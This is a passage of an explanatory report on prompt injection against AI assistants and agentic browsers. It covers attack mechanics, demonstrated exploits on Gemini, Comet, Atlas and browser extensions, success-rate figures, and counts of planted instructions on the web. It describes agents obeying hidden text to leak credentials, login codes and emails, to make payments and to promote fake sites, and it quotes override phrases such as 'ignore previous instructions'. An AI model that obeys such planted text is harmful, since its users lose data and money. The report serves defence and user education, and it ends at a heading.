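# Prompt manipulation as a risk to users, and the case for teaching users about it

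## How planted text can take over an AI assistant, and where the user comes in

Prompt manipulation means changing what an AI assistant does by tampering with the text it receives. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot run on large language models, which are programs that take in text, called the prompt, and continue it. When an assistant can only chat, manipulation produces a bad answer. An AI agent can do more damage because it can use tools to take actions, such as sending email, buying things or running commands. An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages and act in the accounts where its user is logged in.

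The main technique is prompt injection, in which text makes an assistant follow instructions its user or operator did not intend. According to the timeline in IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, researchers at the company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. The data scientist Riley Goodside found it independently and posted about it that September, and the programmer Simon Willison named it the next day. AI companies and government security agencies now publish advice on how users can protect themselves. How much this advice helps depends on whether users have any decisions to make during an attack.

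### Three everyday forms

In the first form, called indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text in something the assistant will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The user may never see the text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) reports that about 70% of the instructions it found in web pages sit in parts of the code that a browser does not display.

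In the second form, direct prompt injection, the user types or pastes in the malicious prompt, knowingly or not. Technical definitions, such as the one in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), usually describe an attacker typing the prompt, but a user can also unknowingly paste in an attacker's prompt, perhaps one that promised better cover letters. A link can also supply the prompt. Most big assistants accept web addresses that fill in the prompt box when opened, and Microsoft (2026) found companies using them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. These prompts combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft counted 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. These were attempts, and how well they worked varied between assistants.

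Those buttons aim at the third form, in which somebody alters the assistant's standing instructions or its memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The alteration can get in by either of the other routes, but it lasts longer. In an invented example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a summary button and weeks later asks for a comparison of cloud suppliers. By then, nobody would connect the glowing recommendation with the click. The user can remedy this, since most assistants have a settings page for viewing and deleting stored memories.

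In jailbreaking, by contrast, the user tries to coax a model into doing something its maker trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Willison's test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is whether an application joins trusted text to untrusted text; if it doesn't, there is no injection. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* points out that OWASP, the body behind a standard ranking of risks in AI applications, groups the two together, so a statistic about "prompt injection" may cover both. Unlike a successful jailbreaker, who gets what they asked for, the victim of an injection gets something they never asked for and may not find out.

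### Why the weakness exists

The developer of an AI assistant writes standing instructions for it, called a system prompt. The software combines this prompt with whatever the user types and whatever the assistant fetches, and the model receives it all as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. In Goodside's demonstration, as IBM retells it, a translation app had a system prompt telling it to translate English into French. Goodside typed a sentence telling the app to ignore that instruction and print a taunt instead, and it did.

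Older software had a similar problem, which developers have largely solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web form, and the database runs it. Developers stopped this with parameterised queries, which set in advance which part of a request is the command, so the database treats everything else as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will find an equivalent fix for language models, because they only predict the next token and have no separate category for instructions. David C would rather developers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and design the surrounding system on that assumption.

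Developers add tags that mark one passage as the user's, another as the output of a tool such as a web search, and another as the model's own reasoning. Training is supposed to teach the model to give each its proper authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the tags affect a model's internal activity. They trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took a conversation about gardening and tagged every line of it as the user's. Passages of model reasoning in that conversation still registered as reasoning at 85% on average, and as user text at only 2%, which showed that the style of a passage had more influence than its tag. The probes' measure of this confusion also predicted whether attacks would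 succeed. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most.

A model can mistake a user's own words for part of a pasted text even when no attacker is involved. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 editing jobs in which a user asks for an edit, pastes a text and then types a stray remark on the line below. Every model worked the remark into the edited text in some jobs, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. One turned "I barely slept last night" into part of a question for a technical forum. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly improve any model's results. Putting markers around the pasted text significantly helped 19 of the 20, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 32.0% to 11.7%. Adding an instruction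 to leave out anything beyond the markers brought 17 of the 20 below 2%.

That last result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to injection. The mistake is the reverse of injection, because the model takes the user's words for data, and a remark about sleep is not written to get past safeguards. For text that is written to do so, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates markers, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

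### One attack in five steps

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to deal with overnight email. One message contains instructions to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. The attack has five steps: planting, reading, obeying, acting and reporting back. The user has five chances to intervene: limiting the agent's access, giving it a narrow task, refusing an approval prompt, checking the answer and reporting the problem. Education could help at these points, though they don't match the steps one for one.

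An attacker only has to send an email to plant the text. The text can be invisible. In a similar example from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a supposed enquiry from a vendor contains white text on a white background. The user can't stop the message arriving, and reading it more carefully won't reveal the hidden text. But the user can decide well beforehand how much the agent can reach. Giving an agent access only to the accounts, data and tools that its task needs is known in security as least privilege. OpenAI's version for its AI browser is to leave the agent logged out of websites when it is only doing research. The principle is of limited help in the email example, because the statements are in the same mailbox that the agent needs for the job. It would help a user who had kept the statements somewhere else.

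At the reading step, the agent opens the message and the planted text may enter the prompt. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, notes that hidden text reaches the model only if the software that prepares the email passes it on. The user's only influence at this step is how they worded the task. OpenAI warns that a request to review all email and take "whatever action is needed" makes a model easier to mislead, and recommends asking for specific things. Asking only for a list of overnight meeting requests gives the agent no reason to look for financial records. However, a narrow request does not keep the attacker's message out of the prompt. In Anthropic's example, the task is fairly narrow, drafting replies to meeting requests, but the agent still has to read the vendor's email to see whether it contains one.

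Then the model either treats the planted text as material to work with or obeys it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) strictly distinguishes these two outcomes, since an injection can be present in the input without affecting what the model does. The user has no part in this step, which happens inside the model. The outcome depends on the maker's training and filters and on any limits the user set earlier.

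If the model follows the planted text, the agent searches the mailbox, which looks like ordinary work, then attaches the statements and prepares to send them. Many products show an approval prompt at this point, a dialog that asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. A user who reads the recipient's address and the attachment's name can refuse, which ends the attack. But an agent answering twenty emails may ask for approval twenty times, and nineteen of the requests will be fine. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many such prompts. One way to avoid it is automated review, in which a second model checks the agent's proposed actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user, so the user has no decision to make at this step.

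Finally, the agent reports that it has dealt with the overnight email. A careful user might notice a reply to a stranger in the summary. But in a covert success, where an injection works and leaves no trace in the answer the user sees, the user has to check somewhere else, such as the sent mail folder. By then the statements have gone, though the user can still warn the bank. Checking helps much more when the false answer is itself the attack. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an invoice email with a hidden block of text meant to make the assistant's summary list changing a supplier's payment details as an urgent task. No money moves until a person acts on the summary. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre therefore tells people to treat AI output as untrusted and to have a human review sensitive actions.

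Reporting the problem to the product's maker or an employer's security team comes too late to protect the user who reports it, but it helps other users because OpenAI can update its monitoring quickly once it knows of a new attack. In a later, shorter version of *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI acknowledges that its tips may not prevent every injection but says they make an attacker's work harder.

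### Attack success rate

Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that make the assistant do what the attacker wanted. The rate applies to attacks rather than to all email sessions, most of which contain no attack, but even at 1%, an attacker who tries often enough should expect to succeed eventually. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with safeguards on, and wrote that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk". The test used an adaptive attack, one adjusted to the defence it faces, with 100 attempts in each test environment.

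An attack is much more likely to succeed if the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks beat that model 4.7% of the time on a single try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or 38% for ten tries and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, so the attempts were not independent, and some targets presumably resisted no matter how many times the attacker tried.

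The setting matters as much. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but on a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Success rates also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero against the later Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a more general test. Users can learn very little from a success rate without knowing the model, the setting and the number of attempts.

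### How far the comparison with phishing goes

OpenAI introduces prompt injection to users by comparing it with phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away passwords or money. The two are much alike, since in both a stranger sends a deceptive message and hopes the recipient will act on it, but a prompt injection targets the AI assistant acting for the user rather than the user.

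As a result, a user's own suspicion may not protect them. The security company Barracuda analysed an email, described by both Mascellino and Arntz, that contained a password-protected attachment for the person and hidden instructions for the assistant. Somebody who sensibly ignored the email could see it again in the assistant's summary of the inbox, marked as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Arntz quotes Apollo Raines, a software developer, who observes that people have learned to distrust email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant", a gap that teaching might conceivably fill.

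An AI assistant can also be fooled by requests that a person would refuse. In Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and the contents of the cash drawer. They argue that a human worker would refuse because people consider who is asking and what is normal for the job, and stop when something feels off, while language models lack that reflex. They call prompt injection unsolvable, though they wrote before the Opus 5 results. They also acknowledge that the human reflex can fail, citing a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their staff.

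Teaching people about phishing also relies on them making a mistake, which injection often doesn't require. In embedded training, an employer sends staff a simulated attack, and anyone who falls for it gets a lesson immediately. In the bank-statement example, the user can make such a mistake only at the approval prompt. If the product doesn't show one, the user has only asked for help with the email. Some older habits still help. An employee who phones a supplier before changing its payment details is protected whether the false request came from an email or from the assistant's summary of it.

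## Attacks demonstrated on products people use every day

Security researchers have tried prompt manipulation on products anyone can install, including Gmail, Chrome and OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. A successful demonstration proves that an attack can work against at least one version and setup of a product. It doesn't show how often criminals use the attack, because the researchers write the malicious page themselves, choose which accounts the victim is logged in to and publish the attempt that worked. Measuring how much planted text is in circulation requires searching real web pages and emails.

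Many of the researchers also have a commercial interest in their findings. Brave, which found a flaw in the AI browser Comet, makes a competing browser. LayerX is a browser security firm. Palo Alto Networks, whose research team Unit 42 reported a flaw in Chrome, recommends its own protective browser in the same report. These interests may influence which flaws the companies look for and how alarmingly they describe them. A flaw was presumably real if the product's maker has fixed it, but there is more reason for doubt when the only evidence is the finder's own account.

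In two of the five best-documented cases, the user could have noticed something odd before the attacker gained anything. In two others, the user saw an ordinary web page. In the fifth, the attack didn't require the user to ask the assistant for anything.

### Attacks that show on the screen

Google's assistant, Gemini, can summarise messages in Gmail. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described a flaw in this feature that a researcher had reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find weaknesses in AI products. The attacker's email looked harmless because the text meant for Gemini was invisible. When the user asked for a summary, Gemini added a warning, apparently from Google, that somebody had stolen the user's Gmail password and that the user should ring a certain phone number. Gemini did nothing else, so the attacker would gain something only if the user rang.

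According to TechBriefly (2025), Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack. But researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Figueroa notes that the technique still worked after Google had published countermeasures. The same idea has since appeared in the real phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed.

Advice could have prevented the harm here. Figueroa recommends that employers teach staff not to treat Gemini's summaries as security alerts. Even people who had never heard of prompt injection would have been safe if they followed the older advice to ignore phone numbers in unexpected warnings and go to the company's website instead. But this warning appeared inside Google's own product, where people have good reason to trust what they read. Figueroa also suggests measures that don't depend on the user's judgement,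 such as removing invisible text before the model reads an email and flagging any summary that contains a phone number or urgent security language.

The other attack with visible signs depended on a more unusual request from the user. In June 2026, LayerX published a test called BioShocking, in which the user asked an AI browser to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle was visible on the screen and rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent had learned that wrong answers won, the game sent it to a page belonging to the user's employer on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The agent copied login credentials from there and entered them in the game. LayerX got this result with all six products it tried: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The credentials were in a plain text file in a controlled test environment.

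According to LayerX, the agents handed over the credentials because they treated the situation as a game and stopped applying the safety rules they would follow in the real world. This is plausible, but LayerX doesn't report testing the same page with a request for the credentials and no game, so the agents might have handed them over anyway.

LayerX reported the problem to the six makers between October 2025 and January 2026. By the time it published its finding that all six products leaked data, OpenAI had fixed the problem in Atlas. LayerX lists Anthropic's patch as failed and its own report to Perplexity, which makes Comet, as "closed / ignored". The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't respond.

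A user who was watching could have seen the agent leave an arithmetic puzzle and open the employer's code, which is odd enough to make most people stop it. However, people often give a task to an agent so that they can do something else. LayerX advises users to decide beforehand what the browser can see and to revoke its access afterwards. That would have worked, since an agent logged out of GitHub couldn't have reached a private file there. LayerX also wants browsers to ask for confirmation before they read anything in a logged-in account. It argues that a single question would have stopped the attack, but the user would have had to refuse partway through a game they had asked the agent to win.

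### Attacks behind an ordinary page

Brave's demonstration on Comet, described by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib in *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), began with a much more common request. A user opened a Reddit post and clicked a button to summarise the page. One comment under the post contained the attacker's instructions, covered by the grey box that Reddit uses for spoilers. Without any further action from the user, Comet looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both the address and the code in a Reddit reply. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

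A very cautious person could have uncovered the comment before asking for the summary, but an attacker can just as easily make the text invisible. The signs of the attack were a login code the user hadn't requested and a strange comment under their name, and by the time these appeared, the attacker could already have used the code.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity had a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix had worked. Brave published its account a week after that test, then added a note that Perplexity still hadn't fully solved the problem. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) described another way to attack Comet, through the screenshots that users can ask it about. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of the safety features of AI agents, found no documented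 third-party testing of Comet. It also notes that Comet carries on by itself once a user has started it, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations.

OpenAI's advice to give agents specific tasks would have made no difference, because summarising the page on the screen is already a very specific task. Logging out of Gmail would have stopped the attack, since Comet couldn't have read the code. Few people will log out of their email every time they want a summary, but they could use a separate browser for the agent and never log in to anything there.

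Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend that browser makers keep the user's instructions separate from the page's contents and check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for. They also recommend separating agent mode from normal browsing, so that nobody enters it by accident, and having the browser ask the user before it does anything sensitive, such as sending an email. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later account of Brave's work, OpenAI adopted several of these recommendations when it released Atlas.

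Atlas nevertheless had a similar weakness. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven AI browsers in January and February and presented the results in April. Both are computer scientists at the University of Washington, and their study is the only one of the five cases that doesn't come from a company. They examined the same-origin policy, a rule browsers have followed since 1995, which stops one website from reading or changing what another is showing in the same browser. A person can therefore have a bank's page and a malicious page open together without the malicious page being able to read the bank's. The rule also covers frames, which are pieces of one website embedded in another, as many adverts are. An AI agent can get around the rule by reading one site and typing what it read into another.

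In the main example, the user asks for a summary of what looks like a normal page with another site's content embedded in a frame. With Atlas in Agent Mode, which lets it act on web pages, the researchers got the page to steal content from the frame and the frame to steal content from the page. The second attack, which an advert could use against the page around it, is more worrying because websites seldom let private information appear in a frame on another site, which limits what the first attack can steal.

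Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet could read across frames too, but the researchers didn't get a complete attack to work on them. They made little effort to fool the agents and simply asked each one to do what a web page said, to see whether it would obey the page at all. Atlas did so and the other three refused. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that a more sophisticated injection might still succeed. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. The study is better evidence of what an agent can give away after a successful injection than of how easily an attacker can achieve one.

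The information an agent could leak varied widely between products. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password the user had typed into a box showing only dots. Firefox sent its assistant only the text of the main page, in a prompt the user could read, and the assistant couldn't type anything into the page. Copilot in Edge seemed unable to detect frames, but it read freely across open tabs.

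The researchers also found that Atlas, Gemini and Comet mixed up information from different websites in their record of past conversations. They describe how an attacker might use this, but they didn't test it. A user visits a fake bank page, which the agent may correctly identify as fake. Weeks later the user asks for the bank's phone number, and the agent, having lost track of where its information came from, gives the number from the fake page, which would look plausible to the user.

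According to the University of Washington's news article about the study, Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers, OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. The article adds that nobody has a clear way to solve the problem without making the browsers less capable.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner don't think users can solve the problem by being attentive. In their paper, they recommend that people avoid AI browsers for now. On their project page, they recommend only caution, especially with Claude for Chrome, which can run its own code on web pages, and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure. Microsoft, which makes Edge, helped fund the research with gifts, but the researchers have published their test pages so that others can repeat the work.

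Avoiding these browsers would have prevented the attack, but users would also have lost everything the browsers are useful for. Someone who wanted to keep using Atlas could at least have left the agent logged out, as OpenAI suggests for research tasks. But Atlas keeps the setting from one task to the next, so a user who logs the agent in for one job has to remember to log it out again before the next.

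These tests are from early 2026, and newer models may refuse more often. However, Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers at the Black Hat security conference that August. The attacks used an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. The five browsers included Edge, one of the more secure in the University of Washington tests.

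### Attacks through a browser extension

Extensions are small programs that people add to a browser, for example to block adverts. In September 2026, the security company Forever Security showed that a malicious extension could take over the AI assistants in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's extension for Chrome (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026). The user didn't need to ask the assistant for anything, and might have installed the malicious extension months before. The extension required two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use, so its request for them wouldn't have looked unusual.

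Each of these assistants accepts commands from one trusted web page that belongs to its maker. The extension tampered with that page and sent its own commands. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, distinguishes this from classic prompt injection. The attacker's commands seemed to come from the maker, so training a model to distrust web pages may not help much.

The damage depended on the product. In Chrome, the extension could read files on the user's computer and switch on the camera and microphone, but it couldn't direct the agent. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome, it could direct the agent but not read files. In Comet, it could direct the agent, read files and get the user's browsing history. In one demonstration Trent mentions, the assistant summarised the user's emails and sent them to the attacker.

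Users could see very little of this as it happened. In the Chrome case, the camera and microphone came on without a new request for consent, according to Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026). Even a user who always read such requests carefully would not have seen one. The extension could also turn Gemini's own panel into a phishing page.

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, two months before the researcher Gal Weizman described it publicly, and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come from Forever Security's own account. The makers of all three paid rewards, from $600 for Claude to $7,000 for Comet, which suggests they accepted the reports. The Hacker News reports that nobody has seen these attacks outside the demonstrations, and that each one works only if the malicious extension is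 already running.

Other researchers have found similar weaknesses in Claude's products. In May 2026, CyberScoop reported LayerX's finding that any other extension, even one with no special permissions, could pass hidden instructions to Claude's Chrome extension, which didn't check who had sent them. In November, The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) described how an extension could use Claude's Dispatch feature to approve prompts and run code through Claude's desktop app, giving the user no chance to refuse.

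The usual advice is to install few extensions, and only from developers the user trusts. Following it would have lowered the risk, but it gives people little help in judging a particular extension. Forever Security's attack used ordinary permissions, and the flaw LayerX found required none. Keeping the browser up to date is more dependable advice for Chrome and Edge users. It takes no skill in spotting attacks, and in both cases the fix was available before the researchers published.

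## How much planted text has been found on the public web

Planted instructions are rare on the public web, and most seem intended to disrupt or turn away programs that collect web content for AI. In the largest count, Khodayari and Acharya found them on 9,676 of about 1.2 billion pages, or roughly eight per million. Some planted text is meant for fraud, but none of the reports described below names a user who lost money or data to it.

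The number of pages that contain planted text doesn't show how many assistants read it (exposure) or how many users it harms. An assistant can also read the text and ignore it, so harm depends on obedience as well as exposure. For example, security researchers at Unit 42 found pages with a hidden instruction to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. These pages count as planted text even if no assistant ever opens them, and an assistant that obeys the instruction still can't send the money if it has no way to pay.

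Five reports from 2026 provide most of the evidence: Khodayari and Acharya's study, Google's *AI threats in the wild*, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* and Microsoft's report on "Summarize with AI" buttons. All five describe real cases of text planted online or in emails. Khodayari and Acharya also tested whether models obeyed the text, as did Zscaler, a security company. None of the five measured how many assistants read the text in ordinary use or how many people it harmed.

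### Counting the pages

Khodayari and Acharya searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and got 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. After checking the matches, partly by hand and partly in groups of near-identical pages, they confirmed 12,075 injections.

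Those injections came from only 285 of the 24.8 million websites in the sample. Site operators had written about 81% of them, and an operator can put the same line on thousands of pages at once. Only 220 of the injections were in comments and other posts by visitors, the method Brave's researchers used to attack the AI browser Comet. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites, although some job and shopping sites were exceptions. People who mostly visit well-known sites therefore probably see planted text less often than the overall rate suggests.

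Most of this text had been online for some time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

Google also searched Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each contain two to three billion pages. It looked for common phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and then had people review the results. Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but didn't publish a total, so the increase could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google's findings are not fully independent of Khodayari and Acharya's because both teams used the same archive.

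Unit 42 used data that its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, collects while protecting customers. It describes 12 cases in detail and gives percentages for the different kinds of attack, but doesn't say how many pages it examined or how many contained injections.

### What the text was for

To study the purposes of planted text, Khodayari and Acharya added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought their collection to 15,387 injections. An injection could have more than one purpose. They classed 8,894 as attempts to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish, and the most common wording was a request for random numbers. They classed 4,093 as attempts to protect personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 as attempts to expose AI bots, for instance by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular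 word. They also found 1,521 attempts to promote a product, website or person, including 48 by or for job candidates, and only 13 attempts to steal data.

The main targets were crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect web pages in bulk. An ordinary user's assistant could also read the text, but it would usually just produce a useless summary.

Google found much the same mixture. Some website owners had planted jokes, and others wanted AI summaries to include helpful context or promote their business. One owner tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and the example it gave was a website author's experiment. It also found commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but thought they were unlikely to work.

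Unit 42's results sound more serious. Irrelevant output was again the most common aim, at 28.6%, but data destruction came second at 14.2%, followed by getting prohibited content past AI moderators at 9.5%. Unit 42 rates each injection by the harm it would do if it worked. A hidden instruction to delete a database is therefore rated "critical", even if no AI with database access ever reads it.

Unit 42 writes that attackers are now "actively" using these injections as weapons, and some of its examples are clearly criminal. A scam advert for military-style glasses contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Other pages told agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or take out a paid subscription. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advert-checking system in real use.

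### Two campaigns aimed at money

Zscaler investigated two campaigns in depth. It didn't search a defined sample of the web, so its report can't show how common such campaigns are.

The first was a website posing as documentation for a Python software library. The attacker filled it with search terms so that it would rank high when programmers or their agents searched for help. The attacker also placed text off the screen telling agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence, and repeated the instruction in a block of structured data, which websites use to describe themselves to search engines and which agents may treat as especially reliable. The site accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and paying in cryptocurrency produced a fake access key.

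Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the site could cheat people directly as well as through their agents. Zscaler connected the site to ten code repositories on GitHub, each linked to a similar site. One of these was the running-shoe page that Unit 42 found, so adding the two companies' cases would count it twice.

To test the scam, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and ran it with 26 models in a closed environment without real money. The agent paid when run with four of the models: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spending limit might not have helped much against a $3 charge, but requiring the agent to ask before every payment would have given the user a chance to refuse.

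The second campaign set up a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar web address. Hidden text instructed AI models to ignore their previous instructions, treat the fake site as the official one, and rank it first for certain searches, including "Is DeBank safe?"

Zscaler asked the same number of models to identify trustworthy DeBank sites. None accepted the fake site when the real one was among the pages provided. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided. Users can therefore make this deception harder by giving the assistant the real site's address, though those who already have it may not need to ask.

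### When the user's own click delivers the prompt

Microsoft reviewed links rather than web pages. Among AI-related links that appeared in emails, it found 50 prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory. They came from companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The most aggressive prompts put a whole advert into the assistant's memory. Website owners can add buttons with such links using free software, which its makers advertise as a "growth hack".

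When the user clicks such a button, the assistant opens with the company's prompt already filled in and, in the cases Microsoft describes, runs it automatically. Because the assistant receives the company's instruction as if the user had typed it, this is a direct prompt injection, even though the user thought they were only asking for a summary.

As with malicious extensions, training a model to distrust web pages may not help here, because makers want the model to obey the user and "remember this source" is a reasonable request from a user.

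Users are more likely to notice this than hidden text on a page. Microsoft advises people to hover over the button, which shows the full address and the prompt inside it. Hovering is little use on a phone, and few people check the address of a button that offers a summary. Users can also read the prompt once the assistant opens, then delete anything it added to the assistant's memory.

Microsoft's figure is a count of different prompts. It doesn't show how many emails contained them, how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction. The harms in the report, such as a small business losing its reserves on cryptocurrency, are invented examples. Microsoft also says it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in its assistant, Copilot.

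### What the searches miss

A search for known phrases can overcount as well as undercount. For example, Unit 42's own report opens with a directive telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, and a simple search could easily count that page as an attack. Manual checks remove many of these false positives, but they can't recover pages the search missed.

Khodayari and Acharya describe their count as a lower bound because they may have missed disguised instructions, text in languages other than English and anything inside an image. A website can also show the planted text only to AI agents and send Common Crawl a clean page.

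Text that promotes a false claim without giving instructions is even harder to find, because it may look like an ordinary recommendation and because Common Crawl leaves out most social media. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested planted passages of about 13 words in the snippets that search engines show for Reddit pages. Moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements have acknowledged that people are already trying to influence AI systems this way.

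Common Crawl doesn't contain private emails or shared documents either. Criminals have used both invisible text and email, as in the phishing campaign that Mascellino described. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes another campaign, which the company Sublime Security observed in October. Fraudsters sent invoices for about $88,000, usually to financial controllers, with hidden instructions for any AI agent reading the inbox. They wrote the instructions in characters that don't appear on the screen, so a search for ordinary phrases would have missed them even if it had covered email.

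The web searches are also several months old, and Google's latest data came from February. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection by August. The web may contain more dangerous text now, but these reports don't include a later count to confirm this.

### From planted text to actual losses

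How often assistants read planted text depends on what people ask and which pages the assistant opens, so it needs to be measured separately from how much planted text is on the web. In laboratory tests reported in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, one system encountered planted Reddit text in 61% of runs when the researchers had altered a single page. It mentioned the planted content in 31% of all runs, about half of those in which it encountered the text.

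*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes a similar test with false data planted where AI research agents might find it. With a minimal prompt, the agents retrieved the data in 91% of runs and included a false conclusion in 61%. With a prompt labelled "Critical", these figures fell to 77% and 27%. Part of the improvement came from agents not finding the data, so judging by the final answers alone would overestimate how well they recognised it as false.

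To test whether models obey planted instructions, Khodayari and Acharya asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections they had found, with each page in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, obeyed in only 5 of 800 runs. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. In some runs the page was too long for the model to process, so a low rate didn't always mean that the model had resisted the instruction.

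These figures are much lower than some of the success rates in tests with adaptive attacks. Most of the injections were crude, and the models' only task was to write a summary. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint says that a browser assistant that can only summarise is "low-risk" and that the impact grows with the AI's privileges.

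Zscaler's report comes closest to showing a loss. The cryptocurrency wallet in the fake documentation had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. The report doesn't identify a victim.

The lack of named victims fits with how rare and crude most planted text is, but it isn't strong evidence that nobody has lost anything. Someone whose agent spent $3 on a fake licence might mistake it for a normal expense, and someone who bought a poor product because of a planted recommendation would have little reason to suspect the assistant.

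## What surveys show about users' knowledge and habits

Many regular users have habits that would let planted text reach their assistant, and fewer seem to know that this can happen. The evidence is better for habits than for knowledge. None of the surveys below reports how many people have heard the term "prompt injection", though an official German survey described such attacks and asked about them.

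### What people give their assistants

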